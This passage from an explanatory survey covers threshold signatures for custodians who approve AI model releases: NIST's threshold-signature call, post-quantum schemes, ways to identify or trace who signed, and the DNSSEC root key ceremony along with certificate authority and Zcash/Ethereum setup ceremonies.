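NIST's call requires every team to eventually submit a technical specification, an open-source implementation, a report on experiments and notes on patents. Brandão and Peralta divide the submissions into two classes. Class N covers threshold versions of algorithms that NIST already specifies, such as ECDSA and RSA, and the signatures they produce must pass the ordinary verification. Class S is open to other algorithms, including BLS.

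Teams first had to present their plans in one of three preview rounds. NIST received 26 preview papers for the January round, 10 for July and 24 for the autumn. At least seven of the 60 concern threshold ECDSA. The original schedule in Brandão (2026), *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop*, set full submissions for October, but NIST later decided to wait until after the last preview round to confirm the deadlines. The process will lead to a report on the submitted schemes, which may recommend further steps, so an official American standard for threshold signatures is still some way off.

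Many of the teams are working on signatures that would remain secure against a large quantum computer. Such a machine could compute discrete logarithms and factor large numbers, which would break Schnorr, BLS, RSA and ECDSA. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) reports that an American executive order of June 2026 requires the most important federal systems to adopt post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031.

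NIST's main post-quantum signature, ML-DSA, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its signing formula resembles Schnorr's, but every number in the response must be small. A response that is too large could reveal information about the key, so the signer discards it and starts again. This size limit conflicts with Shamir's scheme. *LaTSEC* (Arzaki, Esgin and colleagues, 2026) explains that Shamir's shares can be any size and the interpolation coefficients can be large, so a partial response would be neither small nor safe to reveal.

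Mithril, one of the submissions to NIST, addresses this with "secret sharing with short shares", according to its title in PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026* (2026). It produces ordinary ML-DSA signatures of 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, depending on the security level. Arzaki and colleagues say that designs compatible with ML-DSA either need more rounds or work only for small committees. Mithril is one of the small-committee designs, which would probably suit five custodians. Quorus and TALUS are other submissions for ML-DSA. *TALUS* (2026) acknowledges a gap in the integrity of the record from its offline phase, but argues that this does not expose the key.

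LaTSEC gives up compatibility with ML-DSA to support larger groups. In its version for 60 participants, each holds a share of about 14.3 KiB, small enough for many smart cards. Arzaki and colleagues estimate that Hermine, a comparable design, would need at least 699 KiB per participant for a group of that size. LaTSEC also lets anyone check a participant's partial response directly. But its signatures take up to 42.6 KiB, several hundred times the size of a Schnorr signature. Setup requires a trusted dealer, and signing takes three rounds.

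LaTSEC also lacks a single threshold. It is secure against up to 6 corrupt participants, while a random group needs at least 46 members to have a 99% chance of being able to sign. There is no firm guarantee for groups between those sizes. The software refuses to sign with fewer than 46 members, but Arzaki and colleagues point out that this does not determine which smaller groups could reconstruct the key if they colluded. An organisation that adopted LaTSEC therefore could not call it a 46-of-60 rule in the usual sense. Other lattice schemes have a single threshold and smaller signatures, but require more communication. For example, Olingo's signatures are 11.3 kB, but each signer has to send 852 kB to make one.

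Signatures built only from hash functions, such as NIST's SLH-DSA, are even harder for a group to produce. Hash functions are designed without the algebraic structure that lets partial responses be added together. The holders would have to compute the hash function jointly, on inputs that none of them knows in full, and Porechna considers that computation too heavy to be practical.

### Is a threshold signature necessary?

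Porechna, who works at the custody company EternaX Labs, concludes that many organisations should not wait for this research. A threshold signature both authenticates the members who approve and ensures that there are enough of them, but only the second task needs a threshold. Porechna proposes that members sign with ordinary keys, using any algorithm they like, and that secret sharing separately establish the quorum.

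In this design, the members jointly create a stock of single-use "slots" in advance. Each slot consists of two secret numbers, k₁ and k₂, and every member holds shares of both. The members also hash their shares with a random value, called a salt, and publish the results as commitments. For each operation, everyone hashes its details together with the slot's identifier to get a number x. An approving member computes k₁x + k₂ using their own shares, reveals those shares and the salt, and signs the whole package. The enforcement point checks that there are at least m valid signatures and that the revealed shares match the commitments. It then interpolates the results into a value that Porechna calls the seal, and marks the slot as used.

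To move to a new signature algorithm, members then only need to replace their keys, which they can do one at a time. They can keep those keys in ordinary HSMs, which generally cannot compute partial threshold signatures. The shares and salts can be stored elsewhere, so that a thief who steals m signing keys still cannot authorize anything with a fresh slot. For 20 members and 10,000 slots, Porechna estimates that each member would send about 12 MB during setup.

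The seal itself adds little to this protection. The enforcement point has no secret or expected seal to check the result against, so it accepts whatever number any m packages interpolate to, provided they pass the earlier checks. Porechna's main security theorem limits an attacker's chance of success by the difficulty of forging a signature, opening a commitment without its salt, or finding two inputs with the same hash. The bound does not depend on the secrecy of Shamir's shares, and it would hold even if every share were zero and only the salts were random.

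In effect, the basic version counts ordinary signatures and requires a single-use password with each one. The passwords are a useful second safeguard against stolen keys, but each member could generate their own without dividing any secret. Secret sharing would matter for the more ambitious policies that Porechna envisages, such as enforcing a spending limit without revealing the running total to any member, and those policies need a separate security analysis. Porechna also acknowledges that once a member has approved something with a slot, their password for it is public, so a thief who has that member's signing key can reuse the password until the slot is spent or frozen.

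Porechna's broader point is sound, and Bitcoin's counted signatures had already demonstrated it. The choice depends mostly on what the enforcement point can verify. If the custodians' servers run software written for the purpose, they can count three ML-DSA signatures now. The three signatures total 7 to 14 kB, less than one LaTSEC signature, and show which custodians approved. Threshold signatures are worth their extra complexity when the verifier accepts only one signature under one public key, as a chip might if its manufacturer had fixed the key in hardware. Porechna suggests keeping the ordinary private key in an HSM in such cases and having it sign only after checking the members' approvals, but that puts the whole key back in one device.

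## Can anyone tell afterwards who approved?

Suppose three of the five custodians approve a model that later does serious harm, and a court wants to know which three. If each custodian signed separately, the court can identify them from their signatures, because each signature verifies only under its signer's public key. The court can't identify them from an ordinary threshold signature.

In the running example, holders 1, 3 and 5 signed with nonces that added up to 14, producing a signature with R = 34 and response 11. If holders 1, 2 and 3 had signed instead, with nonces 3, 5 and 6, their partial responses would have been 8, 11 and 9, which add up to 28, or 11 modulo 17. The signature would have been the same. Every quorum's shares interpolate to the same key, so the signature does not show which quorum produced it.

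*Threshold signatures and accountability* (Poelstra, 2019) describes a company with a 2-of-3 rule that might keep two keys online for daily use and a third offline for emergencies. An unexpected signature from the offline key would be a warning that someone had stolen that key, but with a threshold signature the company cannot tell which two keys signed.

### Why a log is not enough

Whoever combines the partial responses knows who sent them and could log the names. Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, object that a dishonest quorum could collude with the combiner to leave a signature out of the log, or could delete the entry later, and the signature would still be valid.

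A log can also contain the wrong names. As Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications*, point out, anyone with a quorum's shares under Shamir's scheme can generate everybody else's. Holders 1, 3 and 5 only need to find the polynomial's value at x = 2 instead of x = 0. The coefficient for holder i is then the product of (2−j)/(i−j) over the other participants j. This gives 3/8, 3/4 and −1/8, or 11, 5 and 2 modulo 17. The sum is

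11 × 15 + 5 × 10 + 2 × 11 = 237,

which leaves 16, holder 2's share.

The three can now run a signing session in holder 2's name. The responses they compute for holder 2 will pass the check against holder 2's public value, because holder 2 would have computed them in the same way. The log could require each participant to sign its entry with a separate identity key. The three could not forge holder 2's signature on an entry, but they could still sign without the log. They take a risk by pooling their shares, since any of them can then sign alone. In normal FROST signing nobody learns anyone else's share, so a log is useful as long as fewer than m holders are dishonest.

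Adding the signers' names to the message doesn't work either, because the signers can name other members. *Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures* (Micali, Ohta and Reyzin, 2001) gives the example of a 3-of-6 rule under which members a, b and c sign a message that names d, e and f. Under the custodians' 3-of-5 rule, any two groups of three overlap, so at least one of the three named custodians must have taken part, but the court could not tell which.

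### Putting the names in the signature

If every member has an independent key pair, a quorum can't compute an absent member's key, however many shares or keys its members pool. Micali, Ohta and Reyzin built a compact scheme on this basis. The members who intend to sign first agree on a list of co-signers, then sign the message and the list together. As in MuSig2, their responses add up to one Schnorr signature, but the verifier checks it against the product of the listed members' public keys:

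g^z = R × (product of the listed keys)^c.

The signature is as long as a single person's, and the list of signers adds one bit per group member. Signing takes three rounds and requires no trusted party. The verifier can also apply rules other than a simple count, such as requiring either the chief executive or three senior vice-presidents. MuSig2 with ten combined keys would also show which three custodians signed, because each combined key belongs to one group of three.

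Some form of list is unavoidable, because a signature that identifies its quorum needs enough bits to distinguish all the possible quorums. Poelstra's example is a 500-of-1,000 rule, which allows about 2⁹⁹⁵ different groups of 500, so identifying the group alone would take about 125 bytes, nearly twice the length of a Schnorr signature.

BLS signatures simplify the process because members sign independently, and anyone can then multiply the signatures together and attach a list of who signed. Members must first prove that they know their private keys, which prevents the key-cancelling trick that MuSig2 also guards against. Some blockchains use such lists to identify participants who sign conflicting records and confiscate their deposits.

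With BLS, however, whoever collects the signatures can decide which to include. Micali and colleagues warned that a clerk with this power could become a "guardian angel" for a favoured signer. A custodian who wants a model released but would rather not take responsibility could send the clerk a signature to use only if fewer than three others sign. If the signers agree on the list beforehand, each knows who shares the responsibility.

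Refreshing key shares protects against an attacker who steals them gradually, but earlier schemes that identified the signers did not let members do this without changing the public key. *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, presents the first schemes that do both.

### Letting only a tracer see the names

Boneh and Komlo's 2022 design hides who signed from the public but lets a designated tracer find out. The signers produce an accountable signature, which identifies them, and give it to the combiner, who encrypts it with the tracer's public key. The combiner then attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the encrypted data contains a valid signature from enough members without revealing anything else, and signs the whole package. The public can verify that a quorum approved without learning its members or the threshold, while the tracer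 can decrypt the signature to see who signed.

Boneh and Komlo's definition of security rules out framing, even by an attacker who has the private keys of any number of members as well as the combiner's and tracer's keys. Such an attacker must not be able to produce a valid signature that traces to someone who did not sign, or one that cannot be traced at all. A corrupt tracer could therefore reveal who signed but could not forge evidence against an innocent member.

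The main drawbacks are size and dependence on the tracer. For five members, the simpler Schnorr version needs 24 numbers of about 32 bytes each, or roughly 770 bytes, plus the combiner's signature. If the tracer loses the tracing key, nobody can identify the signers, and if the key leaks, whoever obtains it can identify the quorum behind every past signature. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* criticises the design for leaving the tracer unrestrained and adds hidden witnesses to tracing.

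Boneh and Komlo suggest that several parties could hold shares of the tracing key. *VeilFL* (2026) develops this idea for federated learning, in which several parties train an AI model together without sharing their data. One quorum can link a participant's faults to a pseudonym, and a separate quorum can match the pseudonym to a registered identity. Honest members of the identification quorum release their shares only after a set number of faults. The design assumes that neither quorum is corrupt.

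Poelstra proposed a compromise that keeps the signature at 64 bytes. The signers produce a separate accountable signature and build a commitment to it into the nonce of an ordinary threshold signature. Any honest signer can later reveal who signed. But a dishonest quorum can leave out the commitment, and nobody else would notice.

| Arrangement | Who can identify the quorum | Approximate size under a 3-of-5 rule | What identification depends on |
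|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Schnorr signatures | Anyone | 192 bytes | A correct list of public keys |
| Accountable-subgroup multisignature | Anyone | 64 bytes and a list | A correct list of public keys |
| Aggregate BLS signature | Anyone | 48 or 96 bytes and a list | A correct list of public keys, with proof that members know the private keys |
| Threshold Schnorr signature | Nobody, from the signature alone | 64 bytes | Logs that a dishonest quorum can bypass |
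| Boneh and Komlo's Schnorr scheme | The tracer, and the combiner at signing | 770 bytes and the combiner's signature | A tracer who keeps the key and agrees to use it |

### Disrupted sessions and leaked shares

Researchers also use "accountability" to mean identifying who disrupted a signing session or tracing who leaked a share. A scheme can do either without revealing who approved a message.

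Identifiable abort means that when a session fails, the honest participants can tell who caused the failure. FROST has this property because the coordinator can check each partial response, although its finished signatures don't show who signed. The check is reliable only if everyone is working from the same messages. In a version without a coordinator, a participant could send different values to different members and cause an invalid signature, according to the FROST specification published through the IETF, an internet standards body. The specification suggests authenticating messages so that the group can identify who sent the conflicting values. CertiK's *Threshold Cryptography II Unidentifiability in Decentralized FROST* warns that such inconsistent messages can lead the group to accuse honest members. A missing response is also hard to attribute, because the custodian may have refused,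 the network may have failed or the coordinator may have discarded the response.

Identifiable abort often adds a lot of communication to post-quantum schemes. According to Arzaki and colleagues, TRaccoon-IA runs an extra protocol after a failure and requires 88.2 kB of communication per signer, plus 6.4 kB for each signer the threshold requires, or about 107 kB with a threshold of three. Another scheme, GKS, attaches proofs to its messages and needs about 3,000 kB per signer, compared with 61.6 kB for LaTSEC in a group of 60.

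Traceable secret sharing deals with leaks outside any signing session. In *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, Goyal, Song and Srinivasan imagine a buyer who offers $100 to every server that hands over its share of a secret, disguised to protect the server from prosecution. With Shamir's scheme, a server that sells its share has a good defence even if the owner of the secret finds the share, because the dealer also knew it and could have leaked it to frame the server.

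Their scheme adds a component to each share that only the holder knows, and another that helps the dealer trace leaks. The dealer can then give a judge evidence against a holder who sells their share, but cannot fabricate evidence against an honest holder, even with help from all the other holders. They call this protection against fabricated evidence non-imputability. The shares are long because their length grows with the square of the secret's length.

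Later work usually assumes that the sellers build a reconstruction box, which Hoffmann (2024) describes as containing some leaked shares and outputting the secret when someone supplies the rest. The tracer feeds it chosen inputs and infers from the outputs whose shares are inside. Baghery and colleagues object that the box could destroy itself after one use, which would defeat earlier methods based on Shamir's scheme because they need two queries. Their alternative cryptographically links each share to its holder's identity, and in its smaller version the shares are only twice as long as the secret. But it relies on buyers refusing shares that lack a valid link. A thief who wants a signing key might accept such shares, since comparing the recovered key with the public key would show whether they were genuine.

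Research on traceable secret sharing is still unsettled. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) showed that easily built boxes defeat the tracing guarantees of all previous work, and proposed schemes that meet stronger definitions. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proved an impossibility result for boxes that can remember earlier queries. Speed is less of an obstacle. In the *TSS-PV* prototype (Luong, Park and colleagues, 2025), tracing took 0.23 seconds for 32 holders and 78 seconds for 256, assuming the box always works perfectly.

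Tracing shares doesn't help once a full quorum colludes, because its members can recover the secret and sell it instead of their shares. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan therefore see tracing mainly as a deterrent.

### When to name the approvers

Micali and colleagues argue that anonymity can encourage cheating. A company's senior officers would more often enrich themselves by signing away its assets if they had "a mathematical guarantee of anonymity". Boneh and Komlo give the example of a bank where three of five executives must authorise a transfer. If the transfer turns out to be fraudulent, the bank needs to know which three authorised it. The signers' identities can matter even when nobody has done anything wrong. Poelstra (2015), in *Efficient Accountable Multisignatures*, notes that whether an escrow agent helped to move a customer's coins may have legal consequences. After a theft, the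 group can also use a record of which keys signed to identify the ones to replace.

Hiding the quorum mainly protects its members from attack. In Boneh and Komlo's example, a web server's key is divided among several machines, and an ordinary threshold signature conceals how many of them an attacker must compromise and which ones are online. When the key holders are people, a public record of who approved shows whom to threaten or bribe, and it lets a briber confirm that a custodian gave the promised approval. Secrecy does not prevent bribery, though. Porechna points out that someone who bribes or coerces enough members defeats every arrangement of this kind.

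People who act before they know whether others will join them are particularly vulnerable to retaliation. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) proposes that signers submit their encrypted names to a group of trustees, who publish the names if enough people sign and otherwise keep them secret. This protection also requires hiding recruitment and network traffic from anyone who might punish the signers. FROST has the same limitation. Its signatures hide which quorum signed, but it is not designed to conceal who communicated with whom, so someone observing the network may be able to identify the quorum.

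Custodians who approve the release of a powerful model should probably sign publicly. They are institutions with known roles, and people affected by the decision have a strong claim to know who made it. An order to withdraw a model could expose its signers to more retaliation, since the developer may lose revenue and a government may lose a system it relies on. It may then be better to hide the names from the public and let an independent tracer recover them, if the extra step does not delay the order. Ordinary threshold signatures suit routine operations by interchangeable machines. If custodians use them for updates to AI chips, they will need a separate record of who approved each update.

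### Proving that someone did not sign

A custodian who approved something can prove it with a single piece of evidence, such as a signature under their own key. The proof need not identify the custodian. İşler, van Kempen and colleagues' *FedPoP* (2025) lets participants in federated learning prove that they helped to train a model without identifying themselves. Proving this took 0.06 seconds in a prototype. A custodian who did not approve has no equivalent evidence and must rule out every way their key could have contributed.

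An ordinary threshold signature does not show which holders produced it. Six of the ten possible groups of three include holder 2, and each could have produced the signature with R = 34 and the response 11. Holder 2 could publish a record of every message they had signed, but a sceptic could reply that one was missing. A signed and dated refusal would be better evidence, although it would not rule out a later change of mind.

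Poelstra's commitment does not solve the problem for a key holder outside the quorum. In a 2-of-3 arrangement, the two signers can commit to anything or to nothing. No change to the keys or the verification can force them to include an honest record without breaking the threshold rule, so the third holder depends on one of them to reveal who signed. Under Boneh and Komlo's scheme, an innocent custodian depends on the tracer, because all five custodians together could not identify the quorum from their signing keys.

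When a signature identifies the custodians in its quorum, the others do not need to prove anything about it. But their absence from the list does not mean they objected, since they may have missed the request or sent an approval that the clerk left out.

Some designs let people prove they were not involved. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) describes an earlier system of anonymous tags in which each user can compute the information needed to prove or deny that a tag is theirs. For approvals, this ability would weaken the secrecy that protects signers from retaliation. Anyone with power over the custodians could demand that each of them prove they had not signed, and once two of the five had done so, the other three would be identified as the signers.

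## How does a public key ceremony work, and what does it establish?

A key ceremony produces evidence about how the key's owner created the key, where it has been since, and whether someone else has a copy, because outsiders watch the ceremony and the organisers publish a record. A signature made with the key shows none of this. The best-documented ceremonies protect the root zone of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. According to CircleID's *First DNSSEC Key Ceremony for the Root Zone Held Today* (2010), the goal from the start was for internet users everywhere to trust that the operators follow the procedures correctly and store the private key securely.

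### What the root key protects

DNS originally had no strong way to check whether an answer was genuine, so an attacker could supply a false address and send users to the wrong computer. The DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add digital signatures to the answers. Software can use these to confirm where the data came from and that nobody changed it on the way, according to the *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) from Public Technical Identifiers (PTI). The signatures do not hide the data or establish which legal entity is behind a name. PTI, an affiliate of the non-profit Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), runs the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which manages the root zone.

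The signatures form a chain. The root zone contains a hash of the public key of each signed top-level domain, such as .org, and the .org zone contains a hash of the key of each signed domain below it. A resolver, the server that looks up names for users, can check the whole chain if it starts with a reliable copy of the root's public key. Most resolver software comes with that key built in.

The root has two keys, run by different organisations. Verisign, which maintains the root zone's data, holds the zone-signing key (ZSK) and uses it whenever the data changes. IANA holds the key-signing key (KSK), which signs only the set of root keys, including Verisign's. Verisign can easily replace its key and does so every three months. Replacing the KSK is hard because every resolver that checks signatures has to update its copy, as CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing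 Ceremonies* (2023) explains. IANA therefore keeps the KSK offline and normally uses it four times a year.

### Who holds what

IANA keeps the KSK in HSMs at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Each HSM contains the whole key and requires several access cards, as in the last of the custodians' four arrangements. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of a site's seven "crypto officers" to activate an HSM. The officers must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign.

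Each officer's access card stays at the site in a deposit box, and the officer has only the metal key to the box. IANA sets the same PIN, 11223344, on every card and publishes it in its policy, so the protection comes entirely from physical control of the cards.

Another seven people, the recovery key share holders, each hold a share of the key that protects the backups of the KSK. If IANA lost its working HSMs, any five of them could rebuild that key. They keep the smartcards containing their shares in bank deposit boxes or similar places and prove once a year that they still have them, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022). Five dishonest share holders could not obtain the KSK by themselves, because IANA keeps the encrypted backups in its safes.

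| Role | Number of people | What each controls | Needed at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto officer | 7 at each site | A metal key to a deposit box | 3 |
| Recovery key share holder | 7 for both sites | A smartcard with one share | 5, for recovery only |
| Ceremony administrator | At least 2 available to each site | The second key to every deposit box | 1 |
| Internal witness | At least 2 available to each site | Joint entry to the secure rooms | 1 to enter, 2 for a signing ceremony |
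| Safe controller | 2 for each of a site's two safes | The combination of one safe | 1 for each safe |

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the 21 current officers and share holders, as well as 12 substitutes. The 21 come from 17 countries, and four of them have served since 2010.

### One ceremony from start to finish

Preparation starts a month or two in advance, when Verisign sends IANA a request file containing the public keys for the next quarter. The file divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days, and the set of root keys needs a separate signature for each slot. IANA limits each signature to 21 days, which is long enough for consecutive signatures to overlap but short enough that one made in error would soon expire. IANA's staff compute the file's hash and confirm it with Verisign through a separate channel, such as a telephone call.

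An administrator and an internal witness must enter the ceremony room together, and neither may stay there alone. The same rule applies to the safe room inside it. One safe contains the HSMs and the other contains the deposit boxes, and nobody may know both combinations. To open a box, the administrator and the officer each turn a key. The officers, like all other outsiders, have an escort throughout.

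The administrator starts a laptop from a read-only disc and connects it to an HSM. Three officers' cards go into the HSM one at a time, and at least three officers must stay while the HSM is active. The administrator then loads the request file from a USB drive. The signing software checks that each set of keys in the file is signed with Verisign's current key, and looks for proof linking the file to the previous quarter's request.

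The laptop then displays the file's SHA-256 hash as 32 words from a standard list, one for each byte. CircleID's example begins "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk". A Verisign representative, whose identity and employment the staff have verified, reads aloud the words for the file that Verisign sent. The officers and other participants compare them with the words on the screen. If someone had altered the file on its way from Verisign, the words would differ.

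The administrator then tells the program to sign, and the HSM produces signatures for the nine slots. The staff switch off the HSM, seal the equipment and the cards in numbered tamper-evident bags, and return everything to the safes. IANA sends the signatures to Verisign, usually the next day, and Verisign checks them again before using them. The 2022 procedure requires at least nine people at the ceremony: three officers, two internal witnesses, two safe controllers, the administrator and a technician. A typical ceremony takes three to four hours, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, and IANA invites more than three officers in case someone's flight is late.

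The latest ceremony took place in Culpeper on 12 November 2026 and produced signatures for the first quarter of 2027. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* includes a recording of the live broadcast, footage from three audit cameras, the laptop and HSM logs, the laptop's operating system with its hash, and the script with the participants' notes. Eight days after a ceremony on 11 February 2026, IANA's cryptographic key manager announced the publication of such materials (Foley, 2026). An outside auditor examines the operation every year, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Document Management Procedure* (2025).

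### The odds of collusion

PTI estimates that the chance of finding a group able and willing to misuse the KSK is less than one in a million, if 5% of the people in trusted roles are dishonest. The figure is easy to reproduce for one site with the minimum staff. An abuse would need a dishonest administrator, a dishonest internal witness and a dishonest controller for each safe. With two people in each of these four positions, the chance that at least one of the two is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. Multiplying these gives

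0.0975⁴ × 0.0038 ≈ 0.00000034,

or about one in three million.

This assumes that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's. But the people in the four staff positions work for ICANN or PTI, so an order from management or a court could lead all of them to cooperate at once. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one event compromises several key holders. The officers would then be the only remaining safeguard, and under PTI's assumption the chance that three of the seven were dishonest is about one in 270. The officers' independence therefore matters much more than the number of staff in the room.

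### What the officers can and cannot do

The officers' main power is to witness the ceremony. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* asks them to give feedback during it and to report to the internet community on whether the staff conducted it properly. If a problem arises at an IANA ceremony, the administrator decides what to do after consulting the internal witness. Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that runs DNS services, instead tells participants in its own ceremonies to interrupt immediately if they notice a problem and to agree on a solution before continuing.

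The officers can also refuse to take part. If five of the seven at one site refused, the other two could not activate an HSM there. IANA could still use the other site, so blocking both would take at least ten of the 14 officers. Verisign would continue to use the signatures it already had, but once the last one expired, resolvers that check signatures would reject the root's answers and their users could not reach websites by name. Refusing to sign one suspicious request is a reasonable safeguard, because IANA can correct the request and try again, but a long boycott would mostly hurt internet users.

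The officers do not review changes to the root zone. If Verisign removed a country's domain from the zone, it would sign the change with the ZSK, which the officers had already approved for the quarter. Under an equivalent arrangement, the five custodians would approve the developer's signing key every three months and let the developer sign each model alone. To judge individual models, the custodians would have to sign each one.

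The officers also cannot sign anything without ICANN's staff, sites and devices. Their metal keys open deposit boxes kept at those sites, so three officers who met elsewhere could not use them. The staff depend less on the officers. When an officer's key is unavailable, the 2022 procedure has the staff force the deposit box open and replace the lock. Staff who did this to three boxes could activate an HSM with the cards inside. Cryptography does not prevent such a break-in, so the officers' role is protected by the likelihood that they would discover it. The procedure requires an administrator, a witness and a log entry, and the damage would be hard to hide from the officers at the next ceremony.

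### When something goes wrong

IANA staff have to document every departure from the script as an incident. Incidents are common. An officer who attended the April 2025 ceremony wrote for LACNIC (2025), the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, that it was the first in two years without one. Their frequency is mildly reassuring, because a record with no incidents would suggest that the staff left out small mistakes.

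In the best-known incident, staff found on 11 February 2020, the day before a planned ceremony in El Segundo, that one of the safes would not open. ICANN had the safe forced open and held the ceremony on 16 February instead. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, the public list of past and future ceremonies, gives the new date but does not mention the safe. None of the thresholds helped, because every quorum depended on the same lock. The delay did not affect internet users, because the signatures were for the quarter starting on 1 April.

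Within weeks the pandemic had stopped the officers from travelling. For the ceremony on 23 April 2020, several of them sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN in advance, and its staff opened the boxes while the officers watched by video. Two weeks earlier, IANA had changed its policy to let a ceremony produce signatures further in advance. The April ceremony produced signatures for three quarters instead of one, as did the next ceremony, in February 2021. The one after that took place in October 2021.

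These measures kept DNSSEC working, but they weakened the division of authority. Once ICANN had the officers' keys, its staff had everything they needed to activate an HSM, and the officers could only watch. Signing for nine months at a time also postponed the officers' next chance to refuse. However, the new policy added a different check by requiring IANA to withhold the extra signatures from Verisign until they come within the usual time limit, and executives of both organisations to approve the arrangement.

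Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher who had held one of the seven recovery shares since 2010, died in April 2021. Recovery requires five shares, so the remaining six holders could still have recovered the backups. That September, IANA added instructions for tracing and recovering the share of a holder who becomes unavailable, and David Lawrence took over Kaminsky's position in 2022.

### Replacing the root key

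IANA planned to replace the original KSK in October 2017. Some resolvers had begun to report which root keys they trusted, but many of these reports were confusing or contradictory, as Wessels and Arends (2026) recall in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. ICANN postponed the change, known as a rollover, for a year and used the time to contact software developers and resolver operators. The rollover took place on 11 October 2018 with only a few disruptions.

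The next rollover was due three years later, but the pandemic prevented it. IANA generated a new key in 2023 and then abandoned it because the manufacturer was about to end support for the HSMs. IANA then switched to another manufacturer's devices and generated the present key, KSK-2024, in April 2024.

APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) explains that KSK-2024 appeared in the root zone in January 2025, signed by the old key, and that automatically updating resolvers must observe a new key for at least 30 days before they trust it. Someone who stole the old key and used it to introduce a false one would therefore have to keep up the deception for a month. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that send reports trusted KSK-2024.

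On 12 August 2026 the officers met in El Segundo to sign for the quarter that included the rollover. The logs in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* show four sets of signatures: one for going ahead, one for staying in the current phase and two for backing out. If the change had caused serious trouble, ICANN and Verisign could have reversed it without first bringing three officers back to California. The custodians could likewise prepare for urgent withdrawals by signing an order in advance and leaving it with someone who can act within minutes, but that person would then decide alone when to use it.

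The rollover took place on schedule on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that it had gone to plan, though some systems had reportedly suffered problems that ICANN was still assessing, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) by JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. IANA will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, and the November ceremony again produced signatures that would let it back out. IANA plans to delete the old key on 29 April 2027 and, the next day, generate KSK-2027, which will replace the current key.

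A later rollover may change the algorithm too. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) would move the root from RSA to ECDSA. A large quantum computer could break either algorithm.

### Certificate authorities

Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' public keys, hold ceremonies to create their root keys. A browser accepts a website's certificate if a chain of signatures connects it to a root certificate on the browser's list. The rules of the CA/Browser Forum, a group of authorities and browser makers, require an authority to follow a script when it generates a root key. An auditor must attend or have a video of the whole process, and then report on it. Authorities generally keep the root key offline and use it to certify other keys for daily work, much as the KSK certifies the ZSK.

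However, the key holders are usually the authority's employees, and the public seldom sees the video, so outsiders have to rely on the auditor. Browsers also trust more than a hundred roots, most of which can be used to certify any website, so a user's security depends on the least careful authority on the browser's list. And a well-run root ceremony doesn't protect the systems that issue certificates every day. In 2011 an intruder in the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites.

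### Ceremonies that destroy a secret

Some systems need public numbers computed from a secret that nobody needs afterwards. One example is Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide who paid whom and how much. Its hidden payments rely on zero-knowledge proofs, and anyone who knew the secret behind the original proof system could have forged proofs and created coins undetected. Zcash's ceremonies were therefore designed to prevent anyone from ever knowing the secret.

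The arithmetic of the earlier examples, with g = 8 and p = 103, shows how. The first participant picks 2 and publishes 8², or 64. The second picks 5 and raises 64 to the fifth power, which gives 93. The third picks 6 and raises 93 to the sixth power, which gives 76. The combined secret is 2 × 5 × 6 = 60, or 9 modulo 17, and 8⁹ is 76. Everyone then deletes their own number. If the first two keep theirs and collude, they know only that the secret is ten times the third participant's number, which leaves 16 possibilities. With numbers of realistic size, there are far too many possibilities to try.

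Real ceremonies produce a long list of such values, and each participant proves that their contribution builds on the previous one. Rebuilding the secret would take every participant's number, so a single participant who deletes theirs protects everyone. At the DNS root, by contrast, one honest officer cannot stop three dishonest ones from helping to activate an HSM. A 7-of-7 rule would give each officer that power, but one officer's absence could then prevent IANA from signing. Ceremonies that destroy a secret avoid this conflict because nobody will need the secret again.

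Public key ceremonies can involve a few people or many thousands. Zcash's first ceremony, in 2016, had six participants, including Edward Snowden under a false name. Its replacement in 2018 had 87 participants in the first stage and about 90 in the second. Ethereum held a much larger ceremony in 2023 for its KZG commitments, which let a short value stand for a large batch of data. Someone who knew the ceremony's combined secret could make a value appear to match false data. The ceremony collected 141,416 contributions, many from people using an ordinary web browser. Some people may have contributed more than once, but this does no harm.

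Anyone can check from the public record that each contribution built correctly on the one before. Participants who trust their own computer do not need to trust anyone else, even though nobody can check that the others deleted their numbers. The remaining danger is a flaw that affects all participants at once, such as a program that gives them predictable "random" numbers. Ethereum reduced this risk by having several teams write separate programs for participants.

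A mistake in the underlying mathematics can defeat such a ceremony even if everyone is honest. In 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company that developed Zcash, discovered that the record of the 2016 ceremony contained extra values that anyone could have used to counterfeit coins. The error came from the published design of the proof system, which the six participants had followed correctly. Zcash removed the flaw in an upgrade that October, and the company disclosed it in February 2019. In 2022 Zcash introduced a type of hidden payment that does not need a secret or a ceremony.

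## Which single points of trust hide in hardware, software and standards?

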